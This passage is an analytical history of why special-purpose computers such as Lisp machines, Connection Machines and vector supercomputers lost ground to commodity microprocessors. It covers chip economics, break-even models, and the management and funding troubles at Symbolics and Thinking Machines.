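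### Vector instructions in ordinary chips

Meanwhile, chipmakers had added vector instructions to the processors that were replacing vector machines. Intel's Pentium III of 1999 had registers that each held four 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a single instruction could add four pairs of them. The Pentium 4 could do the same with two pairs of 64-bit numbers, the size most scientists needed. Later chips for PCs and servers had wider registers, which eventually held eight 64-bit numbers.

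A Cray-1 could add 64 pairs of numbers with one instruction. A chip with the widest registers needs 8, a Pentium 4 needs 32, and a processor that handles one pair at a time needs 64. Short registers save fewer instructions than the Cray-1's long ones, but they need far fewer circuits and are useful even when a program has only a few numbers to process.

Intel added these instructions largely for video, sound and three-dimensional games. Woodbury had been right that ordinary programs could use some vector hardware, and mass-market sales paid for it. Older supercomputer techniques had already spread in the same way. The National Research Council traces pipelined instructions and interleaved memory, both now common in microprocessors, to IBM's Stretch, a supercomputer of the early 1960s that was considered a failure.

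### What the bandwidth objectors got right

McCalpin had asked whether makers of ordinary microprocessors would ever pay for enough memory bandwidth to keep vector hardware busy, and mostly they did not. The National Research Council found that the memory bandwidth of commodity microprocessors grew by 38% a year from 1982 to 2004, but by only 23% a year after 1995, much more slowly than their performance. At 23% a year, bandwidth grows about sixfold in nine years, while a processor improving at the 60% a year Bell had assumed becomes almost 70 times as fast.

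Vector instructions made the shortage of memory bandwidth worse. If each addition requires 24 bytes of memory traffic, a processor that completes eight additions per cycle needs 192 bytes per cycle to stay busy. That equals the combined peak memory bandwidth per cycle of all eight processors in a Y-MP.

In Saini and Bailey's 1996 results, one NEC SX-4 processor was 4.6 times as fast as one Origin2000 processor on a problem that consists almost entirely of calculation. On the conjugate gradient problem, which fetches data from memory in an irregular pattern, it was 19 times as fast. The Origin2000 needed 31 processors to finish that problem in about the same time as a single SX-4 processor.

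Fourier transforms, which many physics simulations use, gave a similar result. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's page *Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers* reports that a Cray T3E needed 256 processors to match an SX-4 with 32. The T3E ran at one-thirteenth of its peak speed, and the page identifies memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck.

But the low efficiency of microprocessors was not enough to save vector machines. A computer that wastes most of its peak speed is still the better buy if that speed is cheap enough, as the IBM workstation was at Ames. Microprocessor companies never had to match the supercomputers' memory, though Colwell had thought they might, because most customers did without it and bought more processors.

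McCalpin's doubts about software proved even more accurate. Fifteen years after the comp.arch debate, the National Research Council found that large parallel machines had become little easier to program, and perhaps harder. Developers had largely abandoned the data-parallel versions of FORTRAN from the early 1990s. Programmers instead had to specify which messages the processors should exchange, and most users still considered their tools inadequate.

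## Why can high sales volume and steady improvement beat a better design?

Beating a general-purpose computer at one kind of work is not especially hard. Astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo did it repeatedly with their GRAPE computers, which calculate the gravitational pull between stars. *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*, an account from the project's tenth year, explains that the calculation always moves data along the same path, so the designers could use nearly all of a chip's transistors for arithmetic. A microprocessor uses most of its transistors to move data along whatever path the next program needs.

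Lisp machines, Connection Machines and vector supercomputers outperformed general-purpose chips for similar reasons. But their makers had to recover the fixed cost of each design from a small number of sales, and pay for a new design whenever general-purpose chips caught up.

### Sales pay for improvement

In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a feedback loop in what they called general purpose technologies. The first computers were expensive and worth buying only for a few valuable uses, such as military ones. Those sales paid for development, which made computers better and cheaper. More industries then bought them, which paid for further improvements. Thompson and Spanuth point out that for many products this loop soon winds down, because the market fills up or further improvement becomes too difficult. Processors have so many uses that the loop continued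 for decades.

A company that sells more chips can spend more on developing them. Intel spent $183 billion on research, development and new factories from 2008 to 2017, and it sold about 400 million processors in 2015 alone. If $50 of the price of each processor goes toward fixed costs, that many sales raise $20 billion a year. A company that sells 10,000 special-purpose chips a year raises $500,000 from the same charge. Cray Computer spent more than $200 million developing its one product. Even if it had sold 65 machines, as many as there were Cray-1s, the development cost would have been about $3 million per machine.

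Smaller transistors can improve a special-purpose chip just as they improve a general one. But a company has to redesign its chip to use them, so it pays much of the fixed cost again with each generation. A company with few customers can't afford to do this often.

Chip sales fund improvements that bring in more sales, but this loop improves only what most customers will pay for, which is why memory bandwidth lagged. The loop can also reverse. If customers see little improvement, they keep their old computers longer, and chipmakers have less to invest.

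### Why electric motors became specialized

A large market does not always favour a general-purpose product. Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with household electric motors, which started out in a similar position. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, or 28% of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton Beach offered an $11.50 "home motor" that customers could attach to the hand-powered appliances they already owned.

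If such motors had improved as fast as processors, one design might eventually have been powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a small fan. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers now fit a different motor to each appliance, from about 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 in a blender. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that the histories of motors and processors differed mainly in how fast performance per dollar improved.

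That is plausible, but a single comparison can't rule out other explanations. Designing another motor probably costs far less than designing another processor, so manufacturers can offer many kinds of motor without adding much to the price of each. Software can also adapt the same chip to different jobs, such as running a calculator or a cash register, but it can't make a fan motor strong enough to crush ice.

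### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a special-purpose machine is k times as fast as the best general-purpose chip, and that general chips become faster by a fraction λ each year (0.52 for 52%). After t years they are (1 + λ)ᵗ times as fast as at the start. They catch up when this equals k, which happens after

t = ln k / ln(1 + λ) years

At an improvement rate of 52% a year, a tenfold lead lasts 2.303 / 0.419, or about 5.5 years. A hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long, 11 years, because each further factor of ten adds another 5.5 years. Engineers might need a far more radical design to get from 10 to 100, and they would gain only one more product cycle. The formula also works for speed per dollar, as long as k and λ both refer to speed per dollar.

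The 52% figure comes from Hennessy and David Patterson's analysis of 1985 to 2005 results on SPECint, a set of standard test programs. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, a January 1995 article in Microprocessor Report, found a similar rate of 50% a year for Intel-compatible processors. Better compilers added another 5 to 10 points, bringing the total close to the industry's "60%-per-year rule of thumb". *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) also found a rate of 60% a year for new Intel desktop processors during the 1990s.

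The Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a blog post that fits trend lines to SPECint results, gives a much lower estimate of about 26% a year for the 1992 and 1995 versions of the test. This is probably because it follows average systems, while the other estimates follow new or leading chips. A maker of special-purpose machines has to compete with the best chip a customer could buy instead, so the higher figures are more relevant here. The lowest rate in the table, from Thompson (2020), is for 2015 to 2018, when general-purpose chips were improving very slowly.

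| Yearly gain in speed | Estimate from | Twofold lead lasts | Tenfold lead lasts | Hundredfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Byrne and colleagues, 1990s | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 52% | Hennessy and Patterson, 1985–2005 | 1.7 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 26% | The Shape of Code, 1990s | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 4% | Thompson, 2015–2018 | 18 years | 59 years | 117 years |

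For Lisp machines, the formula's answer depends heavily on which programs customers cared about. In Gabriel's tests, which ended in late 1984, the Symbolics 3600 was about 3.3 times as fast as the Sun workstation on two of the benchmarks. At 52% improvement a year, that lead would have lasted just under three years, until the second half of 1987. This is believable, since Symbolics' product sales began to fall in its 1987 financial year. The 32-fold lead on the Frpoly benchmark would have lasted more than eight years.

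The formula also assumes that the special-purpose machine stays the same. If its maker improves it by a fraction σ each year, the lead lasts ln k / ln((1 + λ)/(1 + σ)) years. In December 1989 Brooks put a Cray Y-MP processor at about 30 times the speed of the best microprocessor on fully vectorized code. Five years later, in NASA's tests, a processor from Cray's newer C90 was still nearly nine times as fast as an IBM workstation. Microprocessors had gained about 28% a year relative to Cray's processors, as they would if they improved by 52% a year and Cray's improved by 19%. The two comparisons used different programs, so these rates are approximate, but they show why the vector business took longer to decline than Brooks expected.

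### Late designs and older factories

A company usually plans its product around the lead it would have today, but customers compare the finished machine with the general-purpose chips on sale when it arrives. Cadence, which makes tools for designing chips, gives an example on its blog that assumes computers double in speed every year. A start-up has an idea for a machine that would test chip designs 100 times as fast as ordinary software. The product takes two years to develop, and by then general-purpose computers are four times as fast, so the machine is only 25 times as fast as the software. Selling the machine takes about a year, and the customer spends another year using it on a chip. General-purpose computers have become four times as fast again by then, which cuts the lead to about 6 times. If computers became 52% faster each year instead, the lead after four years would be about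 19 times.

Bell estimated that a supercomputer took three to seven years to develop. If general-purpose competitors get 52% faster each year, a planned tenfold lead shrinks to 2.8 times after three years and 1.2 times after five. After seven years, the new machine is about half as fast as its competitors.

Engineers on a long project can also end up solving problems that the mass market is about to solve. The designers of GRAPE-6, a later machine in the Tokyo series, built their own network hardware because they assumed that fast single-processor computers would stay about the same price and that fast network adapters would stay expensive. *GRAPE-6* reports that by 2003 a PC costing less than $2,000 was about as fast as the best RISC systems. A design that gave each processor board its own PC would have been much easier to develop, but it wasn't an option until 2000, after the team had committed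 to the harder design.

Small companies often save money by using an older manufacturing process. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a special-purpose chip in 2018 at about $80 million with the newest process and $30 million with an older one. *Moonwalk*, a 2017 paper by Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues subtitled "accelerators will use old silicon", argues that whether a special chip is feasible for a given use depends directly on controlling this fixed cost.

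Using an older manufacturing process saves money but makes the chip slower. Intel moved to a new generation of manufacturing every 1.9 years between 1994 and 2004, according to Byrne and colleagues. If all of the 52% yearly gain had come from manufacturing, a chip one generation behind would have lost a factor of 2.2 in speed, and a chip two generations behind a factor of 4.9. The actual loss was smaller, because part of the gain came from better processor designs and compilers. Still, a special-purpose chip with only a twofold speed advantage could lose most or all of it by using an older process.

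Custom chips like GRAPE's had been the cheaper option, but according to *Hierarchical N-body simulations with auto-tuning for heterogeneous systems* (2011), the rising cost of making a processor eventually put them beyond the means of a single research group.

Customers could benefit from steady improvement by waiting to buy. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (December 1999), calculated when this made sense. When the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, any job that would take more than 26 months on today's computer will finish sooner if the buyer waits for a faster one. A job of 100 months finishes soonest, after 61 months in total, if the buyer waits 35 months and then computes for 26.

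A special-purpose machine with a tenfold lead would finish that job in 10 months. A customer with one large, urgent problem could therefore be right to buy it even if ordinary computers would overtake it in a few years. But the maker needed to keep finding such customers after the lead had shrunk.

### How many chips does a special design need to sell?

The formula for how long a lead lasts leaves out price. Thompson and Spanuth built a model that includes it by asking how much work a buyer could get from general-purpose chips for the price of one special-purpose chip.

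| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Pₛ | Speed of the special chip, which stays constant | – |
| Pᵤ | Speed of the first general chip | – |
| λ | Improvement rate of general chips, in speed per dollar | 48% or 8% |
| r | The same rate for continuous growth, ln(1 + λ) | 0.392 or 0.077 |
| m | Years a buyer keeps each general chip | 4 |
| κ | Cost of making one more chip of either kind | $50 |
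| F | Fixed cost of the special chip | $30 million |
| N | Number of special chips made | – |
| T | Years of general chips that the price of one special chip would pay for | – |

The buyer can spend the money on one special chip and use it for T years, or on a series of general chips, each replaced after m years. The special chip does PₛT units of work in that time. The speed of the general chips grows as Pᵤeʳᵗ, and adding this up over T years gives Pᵤ(eʳᵀ − 1)/r. The special chip is the better choice if PₛT is at least as large. Dividing both sides by PᵤT gives

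Pₛ/Pᵤ ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the whole period, divided by the speed of the first one. The special chip's lead has to be at least that large.

The length of the period depends on prices. A special chip costs κ to make plus its share of the fixed cost, F/N. From Intel's accounts, Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a general chip's share of fixed costs is about equal to the cost of making it, so its total cost is 2κ. If both makers add the same percentage for profit, the ratio of prices equals the ratio of costs, and

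T = m × (κ + F/N) / 2κ = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN))

If a special chip sells 83,000 copies while general chips improve by 48% a year, it has to be roughly 100 times as fast as the first general chip to break even. Each copy's share of the $30 million fixed cost is $361, which brings its total cost to $411. The same money buys 4.11 general chips at $100 each, which last about 16.5 years if each is used for four. Multiplying that time by the growth rate r = ln 1.48 gives 6.45, and (e^6.45 − 1)/6.45 is about 98.

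The next table gives their break-even volumes, along with the period T that each one implies.

| Lead of the special chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | T | Chips needed at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16.5 years | 15,000 | 84 years |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 47 years |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 16 years |

At the faster rate, even an extraordinary chip needs a market of many tens of thousands of units. At the slower rate, a chip with a twofold lead needs about the same volume as one with a hundredfold lead needed at the faster rate. The table uses costs from the 2010s, so we can't use it to work out how many chips Symbolics or Thinking Machines would have needed, but it does show how strongly the required volume depends on λ.

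### Eighty-four years of replacements

The model unrealistically assumes that a buyer purchases general chips one after another, even over the long periods in the table. With a hundredfold lead and 8% improvement, the buyer's alternative is to purchase 21 general chips in turn and use each for four years, for a total of 84 years. A buyer with the money for 21 chips could install them all at once, as many laboratories did with workstations and PC clusters.

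If the work divides perfectly, those 21 chips are together 21 times as fast as one. The special chip is still almost five times as fast as the whole group, so in this comparison it does much better than break even. When buyers can run general chips side by side and keep both kinds for the same length of time, the special chip pays as soon as its lead k exceeds the ratio of the prices. With the same costs as before, that requires

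N ≥ F / (κ(2k − 1))

This formula no longer includes the improvement rate, but the rate matters again if the special chip is late, because k shrinks during the delay. The table compares the two ways of buying, and the last column adds a three-year delay in which general chips improve by 48% a year.

| Lead when design begins | One general chip at a time, 48% a year | General chips side by side, no delay | General chips side by side, three-year delay |
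|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 32,000 | 116,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,600,000 |

The original model greatly overstates how many sales a chip with a very large lead needs. A delay harms a chip with a small lead more than the rule of one chip at a time does. The special chip would do somewhat better on real programs than this table shows, because by Amdahl's law 21 general chips seldom do 21 times the work of one.

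The model also counts work done in year 16 as equal to work done in year 1. In the example with 83,000 chips, the general chips catch up with the special one after less than 12 years and end up more than six times as fast. About four fifths of their total work comes in the last four years. A company that needs results soon would prefer the special chip even at a much lower volume.

Some buyers would not have to choose between specialized and general chips. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* points out that designers can put both kinds of circuit on the same chip, an option the model leaves out. The special circuits then benefit from the general chip's sales volume, as vector instructions did in Intel's processors.

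### How fast were prices falling?

The model's improvement rates also have a problem. The 48% and 8% come from the US government's producer price index for microprocessors, in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. Byrne and colleagues list them as yearly falls in the price of a chip of constant quality, but Thompson and Spanuth use them as yearly gains in speed per dollar. A 48% fall in price is a 92% gain in speed per dollar, because each dollar then buys 1/0.52, or 1.92, times as much computing.

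At an annual gain of 92%, a hundredfold lead requires about 152,000 chips in the model, and a tenfold lead requires 340,000. A twofold lead does not pay at any volume. The correction strengthens their case for the years when general chips improved quickly. It hardly affects the slow period, because an 8% fall in price is a gain of about 9%.

But the 8% figure is doubtful. The government's index followed the price of each chip model over time, which worked while Intel cut the price of old models whenever it released a faster one. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 or 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about one in ten of those introduced in 2012. By then it was releasing faster models at similar prices and leaving the old list prices alone, so such an index could miss much of the improvement.

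Byrne and colleagues compared the prices of newly introduced chips, adjusting for speed on standard tests, and found that prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013. If speed per dollar therefore rose by 75% a year, a specialized chip with a tenfold lead would need sales of about 271,000, ten times the 27,000 in the original table.

That figure is probably too high for the buyer in the model, who spends the same amount on each new chip. In the regression for 2012 and 2013, an Intel chip that was 10% faster cost about 30% more. The regression also implies that the speed available at a fixed price rose by about 20% in a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead needs about 67,000 chips. Thompson and Spanuth are probably right that special-purpose chips became easier to justify after the mid-2000s, but the size of the change is much less certain than their table suggests.

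### The cost of rewriting software

Customers often have to rewrite their programs to run on the special chip, and the model so far leaves out that cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate it at about $11 a line, assuming that a programmer finishes five lines an hour and costs an employer about $55 an hour. For a program of 100,000 lines, that is roughly $1.1 million. Adding this to a fixed cost of $30 million raises the number of chips needed by only about 4%.

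Rewriting a program as large as Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million, if it were technically possible. At the 48% rate, including that cost raises the sales needed by a chip with a tenfold lead from 167,000 units to nearly 3 million.

The cost also multiplies when customers have their own programs. If a hundred laboratories each rewrite 100,000 lines, together they spend $110 million, and the break-even volume rises to about 780,000 chips. This spending doesn't appear in the chipmaker's accounts, but customers will include it when they compare prices. The Cray-1's compiler had spared its customers most of this expense.

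High volume alone does not solve this problem. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a special-purpose processor called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. The console gave the chip a far larger market than any supercomputer could have, but its makers discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was so difficult to program.

The cost of rewriting software can also protect a special-purpose machine once it has customers. A company that has adapted its programs to unusual hardware would have to pay to adapt them again if it switched, so Thompson and Spanuth expect such customers to stay even if general-purpose chips start improving quickly again.

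## Was it the chips, or the companies, their customers and their funders?

A cost model can show how many chips a company needs to sell, but people who worked at Symbolics and Thinking Machines often blamed the companies' failures on poor managers, the end of the 1980s boom in artificial intelligence, the loss of government money, and the programs that their machines couldn't run. All of these problems were real, but it is harder to tell which of them would have ruined a company whose machines had kept their performance lead.

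### What was Symbolics for?

Graylin and colleagues interviewed founders and engineers of Symbolics and concluded that the company was mainly to blame for its own failure. Almost everyone they asked had a different idea of its long-term goal. In its 1985 annual report, Symbolics had promised leadership in computers for artificial intelligence, but Russell Noftsker, the chief executive, told them that it was "never an AI company" and had always made workstations. The engineer David Moon thought the main goal was to help people develop very complex software quickly, and that another influential goal was to have fun trying out far-out ideas.

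Symbolics engineers built whatever interested them. No supplier sold monitors with the resolution they wanted, so the company made its own. It also designed its own chips, operating system, email program and network software. Moon later regretted the time spent on early versions of displays, laser printers and networks that other companies soon made better and more cheaply. In 1987 Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research and development. The 3600 came out about a year late, and the next generation about two years late.

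Symbolics also tied its software to its hardware, so between 1986 and 1988 many potential customers who wanted only the software had to buy a Lisp machine to get it. Brian Sear, who joined in December 1986 to run operations, wanted to sell the two separately. Noftsker preferred to concentrate on expensive machines, and the board, tired of their arguments, forced both men out. The company did not switch completely to selling software until 1993, the year it petitioned for bankruptcy.

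Symbolics had missed an earlier chance to sell software for ordinary computers. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) reports that Symbolics laid off a group of programmers in 1983 who were developing Lisp for such machines. They helped found Lucid, whose software let Sun and Apollo workstations compete with Symbolics' computers.

Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics who left in 1988, agrees with much of this criticism. He adds in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that the company signed long leases on offices and a factory for growth that never came, and then couldn't find tenants for the empty space. He also says the company treated the value of special Lisp hardware as dogma. Colleagues felt that anyone who questioned it "just didn't get it", so the company was slow to admit that Lisp on ordinary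 workstations had become good enough for most purposes.

Poor management doesn't easily explain why the trouble started when it did, because Symbolics had made serious mistakes from the beginning. In 1984, for example, it began selling a new model before the machine was ready, and orders for the existing one dried up. Yet revenue kept growing until 1986. Graylin and colleagues concede that demand in the early 1980s was strong enough to carry the company through almost any number of mistakes. Tom Knight, another founder, told Phillips that Symbolics's management and marketing were never better than mediocre, but that the company would probably have struggled even if they had been better.

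### Thinking Machines and its landlord

Taubes makes a similar case against the managers of Thinking Machines. He says the founders started without a business plan and spent a year arguing about whether to build a machine for AI researchers or a more flexible one. Years later, they took another 18 months to agree on using standard processors. Taubes argues against what he calls the standard explanation, that cuts in science funding after the cold war ruined a great company.

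After Thinking Machines made its first profit, in 1989, its chief executive, Sheryl Handler, signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, or about $37 a square foot. The software company Lotus was paying $8 a square foot almost across the street. Handler also turned down every proposal for a merger or a sale of shares to the public. When the company finally looked for a partner, Sun and IBM were interested but didn't want to take on its debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

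In *No future for Thinking Machines*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis says he had wanted to sell the company to IBM. He recalls seeing that parallel computers would end up as boxes of commodity microprocessors and that there was no good business in making them. If he remembers his reasoning correctly, selling early would have been the right response to the change in chips. A sale would have helped the company's investors and employees, but it would not have kept the original Connection Machine on the market.

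The better evidence against the managers is the business they neglected. Large companies had begun to search their sales records for patterns in what customers bought, and Thinking Machines sold two Connection Machines to American Express. Its managers got stuck debating whether to set up a group for such customers. Hillis later complained that the real money was in "handling Wal-Mart's inventory" when he would rather have searched for the origins of the universe. After the bankruptcy, software for searching large databases helped make the company profitable again.

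### The end of the expert-systems boom

Many customers bought Lisp machines to build expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to the facts of a case. Stanford's MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a physician. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. According to Phillips, actual revenue averaged around $400 million, so even the lowest forecast was about five times too high.

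Some expert systems were worth their cost. American Express used one on a Symbolics machine to help its staff decide whether to approve card purchases, and the productivity savings alone gave it a return of 45% to 67% on its investment. But many companies built a prototype and never put it into use. Somebody had to turn an expert's knowledge into rules, keep them up to date and connect the program to the company's databases, and few customers had staff who could do this.

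Much of the demand for Lisp machines also came, directly or indirectly, from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It funded many of the laboratories that bought the machines, and it cut this funding in the late 1980s. Graylin and colleagues attribute many of Symbolics' sales to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Weinreb doubts this, but says their argument would be correct if it referred to DARPA instead.

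Symbolics' product sales were already falling in its 1987 financial year, and Weinreb dates the backlash against expert systems to around 1988, so the backlash made the decline worse but probably didn't start it. A drop in government funding is a more likely cause. Chuck Williams, a founder of the expert-systems company Inference, recalled that many AI companies got into trouble in early 1987 as government interest waned. But Sun's workstations had also become a reasonable alternative by then, so we can't tell from the dates whether sales fell because there were fewer customers or because the competition had improved.

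Phillips adds that the market was running out of new buyers by 1987, because the people who wanted Lisp machines already owned them. A company in this position has to sell replacements to its existing customers, and those customers could now compare a new Lisp machine with a Sun.

### Who paid for the Connection Machines?

Thinking Machines depended even more on DARPA. The agency gave it a $4.5 million contract in 1984 to build its first machine, then helped laboratories buy Connection Machines. Taubes reports that DARPA subsidized about 24 sales, sometimes paying the whole price. The subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue up to that point.

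The Wall Street Journal revealed this arrangement in August 1991, and rival companies protested. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had helped place 24 systems from Thinking Machines and 44 from Intel, but had made no major purchase from their main rivals at the time. *GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research* (Osuna and Weingarten, 1993) notes that the auditors cleared the agency of serious misconduct but agreed that its narrow choice had held back research at other manufacturers. The government ended the special treatment, and Thinking Machines then made a large loss in 1992.

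In his 2016 interview, Hillis also accuses Cray of applying political pressure. He says new rules stopped his company from exporting its machines, limited it to one sale among the Energy Department's laboratories, and restricted government buyers to supercomputers compatible with those they already had. He is not a neutral witness, and his recollection that Cray went bankrupt a few years later is true of Cray Computer but not of Cray Research.

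The end of the cold war is a weak explanation, because the US government was still spending heavily on this kind of computing. In the 1993 financial year, a joint programme of federal agencies planned to spend about $800 million on high-performance computing and networks, $275 million of it through DARPA. But Thinking Machines had lost its privileged access to that money. Its earlier sales had also overstated demand, because some customers had paid little or nothing.

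### Programs that ran somewhere else

Weinreb divides Symbolics' customers into those who used its machines to write programs and those who wanted to run programs written by others. Symbolics did well with the first group but knew that it needed the second in order to grow. Only one software company, ICAD, which made a computer-aided design system, ever built a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines.

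Buyers in the second group wanted a computer that could also run their other programs. Unix made this easier, because programmers could easily move a program from one maker's Unix workstation to another's. Unlike Symbolics, a workstation company therefore no longer had to develop all its own software.

Software is also expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to copy, so its makers prefer computers with many users. The National Academies noted that microprocessor-based computers had "an enormous body of software" while supercomputers had only a limited amount. Supercomputers lacked software partly because they sold in low numbers, and the lack of software made further sales harder. This makes it difficult to separate software from sales volume as an explanation.

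Applied Expert Systems (Apex) used money from Travelers Insurance to develop PlanPower, a financial-planning program written in Lisp, which it sold as a finished application. PlanPower ran on a Xerox Lisp machine, and in 1985 Apex agreed to buy 1,000 of these machines for $20 million. The program worked, but other potential customers balked at installing special hardware.

Apex had other problems too. Most financial planners didn't use computers at all, and some feared that PlanPower would take their jobs. Then a change in tax law destroyed the tax shelters that Travelers had been creating. Travelers dropped out, and Apex's yearly revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million. Running PlanPower on an ordinary PC would not have prevented that.

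Palladian, the other company, sold a $95,000 program that advised corporations on investment decisions and ran on Symbolics machines. Palladian moved it to Apollo workstations in March 1987 to lower the price, but closed two years later. Its founder, Phil Cooper, thought the company had stayed with Lisp and Symbolics for too long. Palladian had charged $136,000 for a second program, which planned factory operations. It sold that program to another company, Carnegie Group, which moved it to the PC and cut the price by 97%, to $4,000. The old price must have kept many customers from trying the program, though the cut doesn't prove that they wanted it.

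NASA's Johnson Space Center wanted to use Inference's expert-system software in Mission Control, but the software ran on a Lisp machine and NASA needed a PC version. To avoid the hardware, NASA wrote its own imitation, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to industry.

### Four owners and one outcome

If bad management was the main cause, Lisp machine makers with different managers should have had different results. In 1986 Symbolics had 58% of the market, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. Symbolics raised venture capital from the start, while LMI's co-founder Richard Greenblatt wanted to pay for growth out of profits. By the end of 1983 LMI had sold only 23 machines, each built by hand. Texas Instruments and Xerox were large corporations that could afford losses on a small product line, and Texas Instruments also made chips and had many experienced managers.

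All four companies left the market, so the mistakes at Symbolics can't be the whole explanation, although they may have made its decline steeper. But this comparison can't separate the effects of the other causes, because cheaper workstations, weaker demand for expert systems and cuts in research funding affected all four.

Software companies are a better test, because many sold the same kinds of product without depending on special hardware. The table uses details from Phillips.

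| Company | Product | Use of ordinary computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Lisp | Workstations from the start | Liquidated; Harlequin bought most of the Lisp business |
| Gold Hill | Lisp | PCs from the start | Shrank from 85 employees to about 10 by 1990; survived |
| Neuron Data | Expert-system tools | Macintosh from 1986, then many others | More than 10,000 licences; survived |
| Inference | Expert-system tools | Many computers by 1989 | Moved into customer service software; survived |
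| Teknowledge | Expert-system tools | Gave up Lisp for the language C from the end of 1985 | Lost $10 million in 1988; merged; survived |
| IntelliCorp | Expert-system tools | Sun workstations, then PCs from 1988 | Made its last profit in 1989; changed products; survived |

Companies that sold software for ordinary computers had better chances than the Lisp machine makers, but none grew as fast as forecast. Demand was weak even when customers didn't have to buy special hardware.

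Lucid is the most useful case because it sold Lisp itself. Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Silicon Graphics all agreed to supply its product with their workstations, so it had plenty of computers to run on, but Lucid's yearly revenue never exceeded $5 million. Symbolics' product sales in its 1986 financial year were about twenty times that. Even if Symbolics had sold five times as much software as Lucid, it would have replaced only a quarter of those sales. Selling the software separately might have saved a much smaller Symbolics, but it could hardly have sustained the company at its 1986 size.

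Lucid's revenue understates how many people used Lisp. Suppose a laboratory replaced a $50,000 Lisp machine with an ordinary workstation and $3,000 worth of Lisp software. It would have the same number of Lisp programmers, but its spending on Lisp products would fall by 94%. Cheap general-purpose computers could therefore shrink the market for Lisp products even if nobody stopped using the language.

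Lucid also made mistakes. It had taken $15 million from venture capitalists who expected fast growth, so in 1992 it introduced an ambitious set of tools for C and C++ programmers. The product was hard to install and took a long time to learn, and the company ran out of cash. Franz and Harlequin, which were closely held and had not promised investors such growth, went on selling Lisp. The Lisp market could support a few small software companies, but it was too small to pay for developing a new processor every few years.

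The evidence suggests that Lisp machines declined because of both weak demand and improving commodity chips. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because they arrived together and the better chips also shrank the market for Lisp machines. But Lisp machines would have lost their performance lead anyway. By 1999, a computer with DEC's Alpha microprocessor could emulate the Lisp processor and run Symbolics' software about as fast as Symbolics' own chips ever had.

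### Other makers of parallel computers

Government connections did not decide which supercomputer companies lasted. Thinking Machines' competitors had different managers and different access to government money. Intel received more help from DARPA and made its own processors, yet it left the general supercomputer business in 1996. Kendall Square Research, whose founder had complained loudly about the subsidies, went bankrupt in the same year as Thinking Machines.

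Too many companies were competing for few customers, and many potential customers couldn't make good use of the machines. GAO judged the available software "too primitive to make massively parallel processing systems useful". Weak demand and poor software can't be separated, because a laboratory that couldn't program a parallel computer had little reason to buy one.

The one-bit processors explain why Thinking Machines had to change its design, but not why it went bankrupt three years after announcing a machine without them. The lease, the late delivery of the CM-5 and the end of the subsidies better explain the timing. A better-run company might have survived by merging or by moving into database software sooner. In *Difficult times post-Thinking Machines*, Hillis recalls that he planned to build a web server next, but investors would not fund a product with no market yet. The hardware business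 went to Sun, which did well in web servers.

### Companies outside the AI boom

Vector supercomputers had little to do with expert systems, so the end of the AI boom can't explain their decline. A shared style of management can't explain it either, because the companies were run differently. ETA neglected standard software, Cray Computer bet on exotic chips, and Convex sold cheaper machines to ordinary departments. Cray Research began installing microprocessor machines as early as 1993, and still became part of Silicon Graphics.

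The cost of the hardware is the best-supported cause of the vector supercomputers' decline, because NASA measured them and microprocessor-based machines on the same programs. But we can't fully separate the effect of expensive ECL circuits from the merits of vector processing, because the trade case kept the cheaper Japanese vector machines out of the American market.

Using commodity microprocessors did not guarantee success either. Weinreb points out that the MIT study of Symbolics does not discuss why Apollo failed. Apollo was one of the first successful workstation makers, used processors from Motorola's 68000 family and did not especially depend on AI. It still lost ground to Sun, and Hewlett-Packard bought it in 1989. When several companies can buy the same chip, each needs some other advantage.

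Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, which had beaten the Lisp machine makers, were soon in trouble themselves. They had moved their workstations to RISC processors of their own design. These were general-purpose chips with plenty of software, but they sold in much smaller numbers than Intel's PC processors. By 1999, Phillips wrote, the three companies faced challenges from Intel-based computers or had already succumbed to them.

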